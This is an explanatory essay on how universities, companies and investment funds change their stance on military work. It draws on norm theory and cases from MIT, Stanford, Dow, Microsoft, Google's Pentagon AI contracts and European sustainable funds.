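# How fast institutions change their stance on military work, and what drives the change

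## What a norm about military work is and how one can tell that it has changed

Many organizations outside the armed forces take a position on military work. A pension fund may refuse to own shares in arms makers, a university may turn down army research money, and a software company may forbid customers to put its products in weapons. These positions can reverse within a few years. In 2018 Google decided to leave a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. In May 2026 Google was one of eight companies on the list in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release about running AI on the military's classified networks "for lawful operational use". (The War Department is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, under the name it has used since September 2025.)

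Google gave the same customer opposite answers eight years apart, and it isn't obvious what changed in between. Its executives may have changed their minds, or the people whose opinion they worry about may have changed theirs. Opinions may also have stayed roughly the same while the money, the law or the competition changed.

Defense work means funding, researching, building or selling something for a military or intelligence customer. This includes both a bank loan to a missile maker and a chatbot that drafts army payroll letters, and people who object to the first often don't object to the second. Reporting that an institution accepts defense work therefore means little without specifying which kind.

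### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared expectation within a group about what its members should or should not do. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) defined it in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the starting point for most later work, as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, broke that definition into parts. A norm needs a sense that something ought to happen, an actor who ought to do it and a specific action, and a group has to share all of this. If any part is missing, she argued, it is not a norm. American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames the ones who don't, so that is a habit. "Nobody should have to live on the streets" states what ought to happen without naming who should act. She calls that a moral principle, because no particular person or government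 has broken it when people sleep rough.

By this test, "AI should not kill people" is a principle, and "an AI company should not sell targeting software to an army" is a norm, because one can point to a violator. "A company should help defend the country it does business in" is also a norm. People on each side think their own norm is the decent one, and Finnemore and Sikkink noted that norms in general seem good to those who promote them.

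A norm belongs to a group, and the people in one company belong to several. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese article relaying BBC interviews from October 2026, describes a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and told the BBC that its growing military work made her ashamed. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows its AI principles when it reviews and signs such contracts. Neither statement establishes a norm for the whole company. Some engineers apparently hold a norm that their managers either don't share or interpret differently.

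One company can therefore change its stance without the norm changing. If a company signs an arms contract and its peers, staff and customers object, it has broken a norm that still holds. Better evidence that the norm has changed is that the objections stop, or that people start objecting to companies that refuse such contracts.

### Why behavior alone is poor evidence

Nobody can observe an expectation directly, and inferring it from what institutions do can lead to circular reasoning. Suppose a researcher finds that the universities in some country take no army money, concludes that they have a norm against it, and then cites the norm to explain why they take none. The universities may take no army money because the army never offered them any.

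Finnemore and Sikkink accepted that evidence for a norm is always indirect, as it is for most motives, but they wanted it kept separate from the behavior the norm is supposed to explain. They therefore looked at what people say. People who feel the pull of a norm justify themselves when they go against it, and those justifications leave a record. Their example was the American government's explanation of why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea, which would not have been needed without an emerging norm against mines.

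For military work, this makes excuses, resignations, open letters and carefully worded announcements more useful evidence than a count of contracts. But as Finnemore and Sikkink recognized, people stop talking about a norm once everybody takes it for granted, and they don't talk about a norm that never existed either. A physics faculty that has not discussed army money in thirty years could have a settled norm or none at all. Usually an outsider can't tell which until somebody proposes taking the money.

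### Stated rules, contract terms and practice

One can look for a norm about defense work in an institution's published rules, its contract terms and its practice. These often change separately. Take an invented company, Larkfield, which makes image-recognition software. In March of year 1, a war breaks out near its home country.

| Date | Stated rule | Contract term | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
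| January, year 1 | No weapons work | Army maintenance contract; bars use for targeting | Mechanics use the software to spot worn truck parts |
| June, year 1 | Unchanged | Renewal drops the bar on targeting | Unchanged |
| February, year 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | One unit starts finding targets with it |
| March, year 3 | Ban on weapons work removed | New clause: an officer must review every target | The unit switches to a rival's product |

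Larkfield's contract had allowed targeting for almost two years when the company loosened its public rule in year 3. That same month, the contract became stricter and the targeting stopped. A journalist who reads only the company's website will mistakenly conclude that Larkfield gave up its scruples in year 3.

Among states, too, formal rules and practice can diverge. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025), in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, point out that the Hague Convention of 1907 requires states to declare war before they fight. Governments have largely stopped doing so since the Second World War, though the formal rule remains. The reverse happened with the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, when governments outlawed war but kept waging it. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that insiders and outsiders can disagree about whether anything has changed. Most outside observers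 think United Nations peacekeepers use force very differently now than in earlier missions, while the peacekeepers themselves often describe continuity.

Something similar seems to have happened at Google. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that after the company signed its Pentagon deal, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, insisted that its AI principles "haven't changed". Even if that is true of the published text, the contract still needs to be explained.

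Institutions state their rules on military work in different kinds of documents. Investors use investment policies, fund documents and exclusion lists. An exclusion is a rule against holding certain companies, often based on the share of revenue they earn from weapons. Universities use statutes, senate resolutions and research policies, and some have a civil clause (in German, Zivilklausel), a commitment to do only civilian research. Technology companies publish ethical principles, as well as usage policies that govern what customers may do with their products.

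Contract terms are much harder to obtain. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the news site The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act for paperwork on the deals that four AI companies signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The suit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. For the later work on classified networks, the government had so far handed over only a contract with OpenAI. Companies sometimes publish useful extracts themselves, but they choose which terms to include. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, for example, includes contract wording on the surveillance of Americans.

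Even the seller may not know how its product is used in practice. According to 王, Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google appeared to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and only limited knowledge of them. Investors' practice is easier to check because many funds disclose their holdings.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink described the spread of a norm as a life cycle with three stages. They wrote about states, and their evidence comes mostly from women's suffrage and the laws of war.

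The cycle starts with emergence, when a few people with strong convictions try to persuade the rest. Finnemore and Sikkink call them norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink think the motives of such people are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. They need an organization to work through, and they always face an existing norm. Some break that norm on purpose to draw attention to it, as the suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences and smashed the windows of government buildings.

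If enough members of the group accept the norm, it passes a tipping point and a norm cascade begins, in which institutions adopt a stance mainly because others have. The early adopters praise those who follow and censure or penalize those who don't. The followers join because they want to look legitimate, to fit in and to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that tipping rarely happens before about a third of the members have adopted the norm. For women's suffrage they put the tipping point at 1930. By then, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, twenty countries had given women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. Some 48 more followed over the next twenty years, many without such pressure.

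The last stage is internalization, when people follow the norm out of habit and no longer debate it. Professional training contributes a lot to this. Medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else, and armies teach soldiers to sacrifice life for certain goals.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned for temperance, a norm that never tipped. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had a theory of why tipping happens or could predict when it would.

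The idea of a norm entrepreneur carries over well to military work. It fits an engineer who circulates a petition against a weapons contract, and equally an executive who tells other executives that they owe their country's soldiers good software. The one-third figure carries over badly, because it meant twenty states in 1930 but would mean one or two of the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models. Finnemore and Sikkink's other criterion, that some members count for more than others, is probably more useful. Britain and France made land mines, so their decision in 1997 to back a ban mattered in a way that the support of a country without mines could not.

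Bernstein and colleagues criticize the life cycle, saying that Finnemore and Sikkink first described institutions as mixtures of norms and practices, then left practices out of their analysis. The omission matters for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. *Norms*, an encyclopedia entry by Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), summarizes research by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss on these weapons. According to this research, the routine work of developing, testing and deploying them can itself create a norm about what people regard as appropriate, without public debate, a law or an entrepreneur to persuade anyone.

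### Whether norms die

The life cycle model mainly describes how norms rise. The change at Google looks more like the decline of one norm, or the arrival of a competing one, and scholars disagree about what happens to norms in decline.

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, argue that challengers can abolish a norm. They concluded from six security cases that the outcome depends on how strong the challengers are relative to the defenders, how firmly institutions have embedded the norm and how precise it is. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, re-examined two norms that Panke and Petersohn had earlier counted as dead or dying, those against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. They also examined the norm against torture and the one requiring declarations of war, and found that none of the four had died. Instead, the norms had become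 obsolete, been replaced or survived in a modified form.

The disagreement is partly about definition, because Percy and Sandholtz call a norm dead only if it has ceased to exist in any form. It is also about evidence. They reject the assumption that compliance measures a norm's strength, since people can violate a norm often and still regard it as binding. *How Norms Die*, a 2014 essay on torture and assassination in American security policy, supports caution about declaring a norm dead, even though its subject is decay. A norm can become latent and later return, as the norm against torture arguably did in 2009, when President Obama moved to prohibit cruel treatment of detainees in one of his first official acts.

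If compliance is a poor gauge on its own, it needs to be combined with others. Dal Mastio and Panizza set out four indicators that Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann proposed in 2019: compliance, concordance (whether people still affirm the norm in treaties or public statements), third parties' reactions to violations, and implementation (whether organizations have built the norm into their procedures). A university might score high on concordance because nobody wants to repeal its peace clause, but low on implementation because no committee checks grants against the clause.

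Scholars who use different indicators reach different conclusions about the same norm, as Lesch and Zimmermann note in *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations* (December 2025). They also review competing explanations of norm strength and erosion, which stress power and coercion, stigma, crisis, the precedent that a violation sets, and the protection that law gives, and they call for research that combines them. When a company drops a ban on weapons work, that alone does not show whether the ban is gone for good or only dormant.

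### Triggers and lags

A trigger is a dated event, such as an invasion, a contract or a change of leader, that comes before a change of stance and plausibly causes it. The lag is the time from the trigger to the change. Both depend on which layer one looks at. If the war in March of year 1 is Larkfield's trigger, the lag is three months for its contract terms, eleven for its practice and twenty-four for its stated rule. Someone who compares a fund's published exclusion list with a software company's leaked contract may find a difference in speed that comes mostly from comparing different layers.

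The word "plausibly" is the harder problem, because a change that follows an event need not be caused by it. Larkfield's lawyers may have drafted the new contract before the war began, or a new chief executive may have wanted army customers all along. Wars, elections and big contracts are also frequent enough that a motivated reader can find one shortly before almost any change of policy.

Several checks help show whether an event caused a change. One can look for documents from the time in which the people deciding cite the event, and for signs that the change was already under way before it. One can also ask whether similar institutions that the event barely touched changed at the same time, in which case something else was probably the cause. *Quantitative Approaches and Theory Evaluation in Norms Research* (2025), another chapter in the Oxford handbook, covers a statistical version called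 event history analysis. The researcher records, period by period, which members of a group have not yet adopted a norm, and estimates how various conditions alter their chance of adopting it next. The chapter recommends using the method alongside close study of a few cases, including process-tracing, which means following the decisions inside a case step by step.

Countries that gave women the vote before 1930 did so under pressure at home, while later ones often did so because other countries had. The same could be true of companies or funds that change their stance on military work. A war might prompt the first few to change, and the rest might be reacting to those few. The time between the war and each change would then show how quickly the first few responded, but would be misleading for the rest.

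## War as a trigger, and why it pushes institutions in opposite directions

During the Vietnam War, MIT and Stanford gave up laboratories that did much of their military research. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Europeans became more willing to pay for armies and weapons. During the war in Gaza, Microsoft switched off services to an Israeli military unit, and Dutch universities suspended agreements with Israeli ones. Each war plausibly triggered these changes, but a forecaster can't predict which way an institution will move just from knowing that a war has started.

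### Vietnam: MIT gives up its missile laboratory

In the late 1960s the Pentagon gave more money to MIT than to any other American university. Time's *Universities*, a magazine report from the autumn of 1969, put the sum at $108 million for the previous year. About $17 million of it paid for unclassified research on campus, and most of the money went to two largely autonomous off-campus laboratories. Lincoln Laboratory had developed a radar that detected Viet Cong fighters through jungle foliage. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded in the 1930s, had developed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Poseidon, a missile that could deliver several warheads.

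Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag (1998), in *Draper at 25*, tell the story of the break from the laboratory's side, and press reports from the time fill in some of the steps:

- On March 4, 1969, students and faculty stopped work to protest against military research on campus.
- On April 21, protesters asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on weapons research. He refused and appointed a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff under William Pounds, a dean. MIT accepted no new classified projects while the panel worked.
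- In October the faculty voted 450 to 11 to try out the panel's proposals. The executive committee of MIT's governing body then decided against new work on weapons meant for operational deployment, and Johnson gave the laboratories a year to show that they could live with this.
- In November, 375 demonstrators blocked an entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory for three hours, until police dispersed them.
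- In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln Laboratory complied with the new policy and that the Instrumentation Laboratory, which MIT had renamed after Draper, did not. MIT would give it up.
- On July 1, 1973, the Draper Laboratory became an independent nonprofit corporation.

Few people had asked for this outcome. The Pounds panel assumed that both laboratories would stay with MIT and take on more civilian work. Many student activists also wanted to keep them, hoping to redirect the research toward peaceful ends. But Time reported doubts that the Nixon administration, which was cutting budgets, would pay for enough civilian projects. The panel members agreed that Poseidon had no place at a university but disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most thought the planes could carry travelers between cities, but the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that governments would use them mainly to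 put down insurgencies.

Draper did not object to a laboratory for urban problems. "But why tear down what we've already built up?" he asked in The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). Morgan and colleagues add that he denied having retired, telling the New York Times, "I was fired."

The missile research continued under new ownership. In 1971, while the laboratory was still a division of MIT, the Navy put it in charge of guidance for its next submarine missile, Trident I, which entered service in 1979. The laboratory later designed guidance for the Air Force's Peacekeeper missile and for Trident II. According to Morgan and colleagues, independence made decisions easier, because the university hierarchy no longer had a say, and it let the laboratory charge a fee on its contracts. Their account is a company souvenir, but a critical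 Harvard Crimson article from 1980, Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, also shows that the weapons work continued. It cited an annual report that called guidance for strategic weapons the laboratory's "principal endeavor". A third of the directors still had MIT affiliations, and more than 300 MIT students had worked or studied there the year before. Protesters were handing out leaflets at the door every Monday. In Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), the laboratory's president wrote, "National security is our mission".

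### Stanford sells its research institute

Stanford set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do contract research, mainly for industry. Commercial work didn't cover SRI's costs, so a new director sought military contracts. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) reports that by 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with $16.4 million at the university itself. SRI's projects included chemical weapons and counterinsurgency studies in Thailand.

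The argument at Stanford began over secrecy. In May 1966, after reports of covert CIA contracts at other universities, the administration admitted that its own electronics laboratories had run a CIA-sponsored study for eight years. Frederick Terman, who defended the classified contracts, pointed out that Harvard had publicly banned such research and generally ignored violations. A faculty committee studied the question for a year and largely endorsed the existing arrangements.

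Three years after the first protests, Stanford changed its rules in about five weeks. On April 9, 1969, protesters seized the Applied Electronics Laboratory and held it for nine days. Some 8,000 people gathered on April 18 to debate classified research. On April 24 the academic senate passed guidelines that effectively ended such research on campus, and on May 13 the trustees voted to separate from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). In January 1970 the trustees presented terms under which SRI would buy itself with 1% of its yearly revenue, up to $25 million. Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Stanford Research Institute Records* dates SRI's independence to 1970 and the name SRI International to 1977.

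Most of a joint faculty-student committee had wanted Stanford's sale of SRI to include conditions barring chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. The trustees attached none. They hoped that an independent SRI would take up a stronger social agenda, and they argued that restrictions would cripple it. SRI's employees also had little sympathy for limits. When one of the university's own electronics laboratories shut that fall, twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them. Stanford had ended classified work on campus while giving up whatever control it had over SRI, where some of that work went.

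### Dow Chemical and napalm

Dow Chemical, a Michigan manufacturer, won a government contract in 1965 to make napalm, a burning gel that American forces dropped in Vietnam. *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*, in the Global Nonviolent Action Database, dates the first rally at Dow's headquarters to August 1966. In January 1967 a magazine printed color photographs of mutilated Vietnamese victims. That October, police clubbed students at a sit-in against Dow recruiters at the University of Wisconsin, and the fighting injured 75 protesters and 10 officers. In May 1968 a student organization and a peace group of clergy and laypeople persuaded Dow to let them lecture its board on what napalm did to people, but the board renewed the contract.

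Dow stopped making napalm in 1969 because it lost the next round of bidding, so another company presumably supplied it. Whether the protests contributed to the loss is unclear. They had not kept graduates away, since Dow reported stable recruitment throughout. Dow also did not need the business, since napalm made up about half of one percent of its $1.6 billion in annual sales, or roughly $8 million, according to Time's *Corporations*. Doan, then Dow's president, complained that the protests fixed Dow in the public mind "only as the company that makes napalm". Dow said that it was doing its duty to the country. That is also a norm, and the directors held to it despite some harm to the company's reputation.

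### Ukraine: opinion turns toward defense

Many European countries shrank their armed forces after the Cold War to collect what politicians called a peace dividend. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed public opinion within months. YouGov's *Support for EU army grows across Europe* (2022) reports that in spring 2022, support for an integrated European army was up from the year before by 10 points in Britain to 34%, 9 points in Sweden to 48% and 9 points in Finland to 53%.

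German opinion moved as well. Dienes and Katsioulis, in *Zeitenwende*, compared polls from autumn 2021 and June 2022 and found more support for a larger military budget. Zeitenwende, roughly "turning of the times", is the German government's word for the policy change after the invasion. Mader and Schoen (2023), in *No Zeitenwende (yet)*, set a stricter test, counting a change in attitudes as a turning point only if it was both significant and durable. Their early conclusion was that this had not yet happened.

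Later polls suggest that much of the support lasted, though unevenly. The Guardian's *Europeans back higher defence spending amid Russia threat, poll finds* (2025) reports on a 12-country survey for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Higher defense spending had the support of 70% in Poland and in Denmark, 57% in Britain, 47% in Germany, 46% in Spain and 45% in France. Such figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a Forsa poll reported by the German news agency dpa, 68% of Germans wanted Germany and its European NATO allies together to spend significantly more on defense. People also find a shared policy easier to support than a bigger national budget. In Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Two Years of War* (2024), 87% of EU citizens backed a common European defense policy.

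Budgets responded more slowly. The German broadcaster DW reported that German military spending was about 1.5% of GDP in 2022 and should reach 1.6% in 2023, despite a special fund of €100 billion. The climate of opinion changed for investors and universities well before the new money arrived. European sustainable funds raised their holdings in arms makers, and German universities with civil clauses came under pressure to drop them.

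### Gaza: Microsoft and the Dutch universities

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on August 15. In late September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the Israeli defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had examined only its own business records, not the customer's data, and had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report.

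Microsoft kept its stated rule but changed its practice after journalists showed that the practice broke the rule. Its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance, and Smith said the company had applied this principle everywhere for more than two decades. The war had been going on for almost two years by then, so the newspaper report, which came seven weeks before the decision, is a more likely trigger. Employees had also been protesting, and Smith addressed his letter to them and acknowledged that many cared about the subject.

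As with the Vietnam-era laboratories, the work probably continued elsewhere. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's finding that the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon's cloud. According to Lawfare, Israeli military officials told the press they had backed up the data before the cutoff. They had a reason to play down the damage, but their account is consistent with the Guardian's. Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel.

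In the Netherlands the dispute was about academic partnerships. In spring 2025 several universities, among them Radboud, Tilburg and Erasmus University Rotterdam, suspended agreements with particular Israeli universities after advisory committees had examined the partners, including their ties to the Israeli army. The suspensions generally applied to agreements between institutions, such as student exchanges, and left individual researchers free to work with Israeli colleagues. The universities objected to an indirect link to the army through their partners, rather than to weapons work of their own.

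### The American operations of 2026

The United States used force against two countries in early 2026, and pollsters asked about both before and after. On January 3, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. RealClearPolling's *Initially Opposed, U.S. Action Gained Support After Maduro Capture* reports that 22% of Americans supported using force to overthrow him in a December poll, and 40% approved of the capture right afterwards. The questions and pollsters differed, so the true rise is uncertain. Reuters (2026) found 33% approval in its own poll, with 72% worried that the United States would get too involved in Venezuela. Later in January, Pew Research Center's *Americans are divided on next steps for U.S. in Venezuela* (2026) found 39% approving and 40% disapproving, with 64% against sending ground troops.

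The war against Iran, which began at the end of February, got a worse reception. Days before it started, YouGov's *Few Americans support USA military action against Iran* (2026) found that 27% supported an attack and 49% opposed one. By late March, Pew Research Center's *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) found that 38% called the use of force the right decision and 59% the wrong one. Both sides had gained about ten points, apparently mostly from people who had been undecided. Pew's *Americans remain critical of Trump administration's approach to Iran* (2026) found the same figures a month later. By comparison, 55% of Americans favored military action against Iraq in October 2002, according to Change Research's *Voters Question U.S. Military Action in Iran*.

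Within these national averages, opinion split by party. In Pew's March survey, 88% of Democrats and Democratic leaners thought the strikes on Iran were wrong, while 71% of Republicans and Republican leaners thought they were right. Among Republicans, 85% of those over 50 supported the decision, compared with 58% of those under 50. Americans were not against force in general. In November 2025, the Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025) found that majorities approved of the previous summer's airstrike on Iranian nuclear facilities, a much shorter operation.

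In May 2026, eight companies joined the War Department's agreements on AI for classified networks, even though around six in ten Americans opposed the war that spring. If unpopular wars simply drove institutions away from the military, companies should have been withdrawing. Withdrawals may still come, since Stanford needed three years of protest before it changed its stance. The companies may also have cared more about having the War Department as a customer than about public opinion.

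### What people think of military AI

Opinion on military AI depends mostly on how it is used. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. The survey covered six uses, three lethal and three non-lethal, ranging from AI that advises a human to AI that acts on its own. In every country, the lethal uses had less support on average than the non-lethal ones, and a fully autonomous lethal system had the least, even though the survey described it as defensive.

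The best predictor of support across the six uses was the belief that AI benefits society in general, followed by willingness to use military force. The belief that machines must never make life-and-death decisions hardly predicted overall support, although it clearly predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon. Only about 5% of the variation was between countries, so on average a German and a Chinese respondent differed little more than two Germans did.

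Americans are more opposed to military AI when pollsters mention weapons or targets. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 69% were opposed. The whole sample split 45% to 44% on surveillance for security purposes.

More Americans support developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons when asked to imagine that other countries have built them first. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48% opposed developing these weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had already built them, 53% were in favor and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that American defense officials frame competition with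 China in the same way.

Polls show moderate public support for AI companies that limit military use of their models. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded broader access to the models of Anthropic, an AI company that refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In a poll that month for a technology policy think tank, ITIF (2026), 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict such uses, and 29% said they should have to give the military full access. Republicans leaned the same way but less strongly, with 43% supporting the companies' right to restrict. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), nearly half of registered voters sided with Anthropic over the defense secretary. In a survey by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), 57% supported limits on the government's use of AI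 surveillance tools and 26% opposed them.

### Four explanations for the direction

Whether a war draws institutions toward the military or away from it might depend on whether people see the war as defensive, how near it is, whom they see as its victims, or whether conscripts from their own country are at risk.

| | Vietnam, American universities | Ukraine, European public | Gaza, Microsoft and Dutch universities |
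|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Away from their own military | Toward their own militaries | Away from a foreign military |
| Defensive war? | Disputed | Yes, for Ukraine | Disputed |
| Distance | Far | Near | Far |
| Victims in the foreground | Vietnamese civilians | Ukrainians | Palestinian civilians |
| Own conscripts at risk? | Yes | No | No |

Conscription can explain the protests only in the case of Vietnam, when the United States was drafting young men and draft-age students did most of the protesting. Microsoft's staff and Dutch students objected over Gaza although they did not risk being sent there. In Europe, the Russian threat made compulsory service more acceptable to some people, and the 2025 survey found majorities for it in some countries. Fear of casualties does affect how people judge a war. Pew Research Center's *Gas prices are Americans' top concern in Iran war* (2026)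 found majorities worried about ground troops and large numbers of military casualties. With a volunteer army, this worry has so far not led to pressure on campuses and companies comparable to that of 1969.

Distance fits the broad pattern in the table but not the details. Poles are close to Russia and strongly favor higher defense spending. But the British, who are far from Russia, favor it more than Germans do, and Spaniards favor it as much as Germans do. Distance also can't explain why the wars in Vietnam and Gaza changed institutions' stances so much, since people usually ignore distant wars.

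The idea that defensive wars draw people toward the military has better support. It fits the European response to the invasion and the Gallup poll, where opinion moved from a plurality against to a majority in favor in response to a rival's weapons. It also fits Iran, since 40% of Americans in Pew's March survey thought the action would make their country less safe and 22% thought it would make it safer. Gaza is harder to explain. Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and by that fact alone the war began as a defensive one. Supporters of the explanation can reply that many people later stopped seeing it that way. That may well be true, but it needs evidence other than the withdrawals it is supposed to explain. The same applies to Vietnam, which Washington presented as the defense of an ally.

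Sympathy for victims explains which way institutions moved in more of these cases than any other factor. Photographs of burned civilians drove the campaign against Dow, and reports on the surveillance of Palestinians led to Microsoft's decision. Europeans who sympathized with Ukrainians wanted to arm Ukraine and their own countries. CSIS's *Venezuelans Welcome U.S. Intervention, But Hope for a Rapid Democratic Transition Post-Maduro* (2026) reports a local poll in which 55% supported Maduro's arrest, which complicates casting Venezuelans as victims of the attack.

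Sympathy for a war's victims predicts who will protest better than it predicts what an institution will do. Dow's directors heard about the victims in person and renewed the contract. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which had built a radar for finding Viet Cong in the jungle, but gave up the laboratory that developed Poseidon, a missile that was never used in Vietnam. Activists objected that Poseidon would speed up the nuclear arms race, while MIT judged projects by how close they came to a finished weapon. In The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*, MIT's vice president for research explained that Lincoln's work was "not so close to the hardware".

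An institution under pressure seems to look for a link it can cut without giving up military customers altogether. At Stanford, graduate students who surveyed sponsored research after the ban on classified work still found about a hundred Defense Department contracts. Microsoft disabled some of one unit's subscriptions but kept protecting Israel's networks. The war and its victims helped bring about these cuts, but the institutions' lawyers, administrators and contracts had more influence on their size.

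## Investors: how European sustainable funds came to hold arms makers

After Russia invaded Ukraine, European sustainable funds changed their stance on arms makers more slowly and less uniformly than the public did. The share of European equity funds in the largest sustainable class that held no defense stocks fell from two-thirds at the start of 2022 to less than half by June 2025. Yet over the same years, a growing share of funds in that class adopted written rules against military contractors.

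The ban on arms makers that European sustainable funds were dropping dates from the Vietnam War. According to Corporate Knights' *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has put weapons makers back in responsible investment*, two Methodist ministers opened the Pax World Fund in 1971 so that churches could invest without owning makers of napalm or Agent Orange. Strict military bans became common in ethical funds in the 1980s. After the Cold War, many funds narrowed the ban to controversial weapons, which do indiscriminate or lasting harm, and some allowed companies that earned a small part of their revenue from armies.

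### How an exclusion works

Fund managers mostly write exclusions in one of two ways. A revenue threshold bars a company that gets more than a set share of its revenue, commonly 5% or 10%, from military work. A product list bars any company that makes certain weapons, however little it earns from them.

Thresholds are easy to apply but can produce odd results. Dan Neale works for the Church Commissioners, who manage the Church of England's endowment. He told the pensions magazine IPE that under a 10% threshold a fund could own a conglomerate with 9% of its sales from missiles, but not a clothing maker with 12% from army uniforms. Large aerospace companies often fall near the line. Thales, Rheinmetall and Leonardo get at least half their revenue from military contracting, as Bioy (2025) reports in *EU ESG Funds’ Exposure to Defense Continues to Increase*, while Airbus, Safran and Rolls-Royce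 get less than a quarter. (Bioy heads sustainable-investing research at Morningstar Sustainalytics, part of the fund data firm Morningstar. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.)

Lists of excluded products vary because there is no agreed definition of controversial weapons. Nearly all the lists include landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. Some managers add nuclear weapons, and some of those managers exempt companies from countries that have signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Some bar only manufacturers, while others also bar suppliers of parts. Airbus and Safran jointly own ArianeGroup, which makes nuclear-capable missiles for France, so one fund that claims to exclude controversial weapons may be able to hold Airbus while another may not.

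Passive funds copy a stock index, so their holdings depend on whoever designs it. A fund manager's own exclusion policy may apply to these funds only in part. The French asset manager AXA IM (2025), for example, applies its policy to index funds only as far as this does not compromise the fund's objective.

### What EU law requires of sustainable funds

Since March 2021 the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has required fund managers in the EU to tell investors how they handle sustainability. Article 8 funds promote environmental or social characteristics, Article 9 funds have sustainable investment as their objective, and all other funds fall under Article 6. In mid-2025 Article 8 and Article 9 funds together held €6.4 trillion, more than 59% of the EU fund market, according to Morningstar Sustainalytics' *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q2 2025* (2025).

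Article 8 requires little beyond the promise itself and good governance in the companies the fund owns. The Article 9 test is harder, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *ESG, SFDR, and Defence Investment*. The manager has to show that an investment contributes to an environmental or social objective, that it does not significantly harm any other such objective, and that the company is well governed. The first two are hard to show for a missile maker because the law gives little guidance on what a social objective is and does not define when harm becomes significant. Eurosif (2026), an association of sustainable-investment groups, notes that the law largely leaves that threshold to managers. Managers also report adverse impacts using a set of indicators, one of which covers holdings in makers of antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons.

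None of this forbids a fund from owning an arms maker. Many managers avoided the sector because their clients wanted them to, or because they thought the rules were stricter than they were. *Are ESG Standards the Scapegoat for Stalling Defence Growth?*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the second group as over-complying. It also points to early proposals, from a panel advising the European Commission, to class defense companies as socially unsustainable. The proposals were never adopted, but managers who expected them to become law had a reason to stay out of the sector.

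### What the funds held

Bioy compared European equity funds in the three classes between the start of 2022 and June 2025.

| European equity funds | Article 6 | Article 8 | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense holdings, start of 2022 | 45% | 67% | About 80% |
| No defense holdings, June 2025 | 34% | 46% | About 80% |
| At least 5% of the fund in defense, June 2025 | 31% | 19% | 5% |
| Average share in defense, active funds, June 2025 | 3.3% | 2.5% | Near zero |
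| Average share in defense, passive funds, June 2025 | 4.3% | 1.2% | Near zero |

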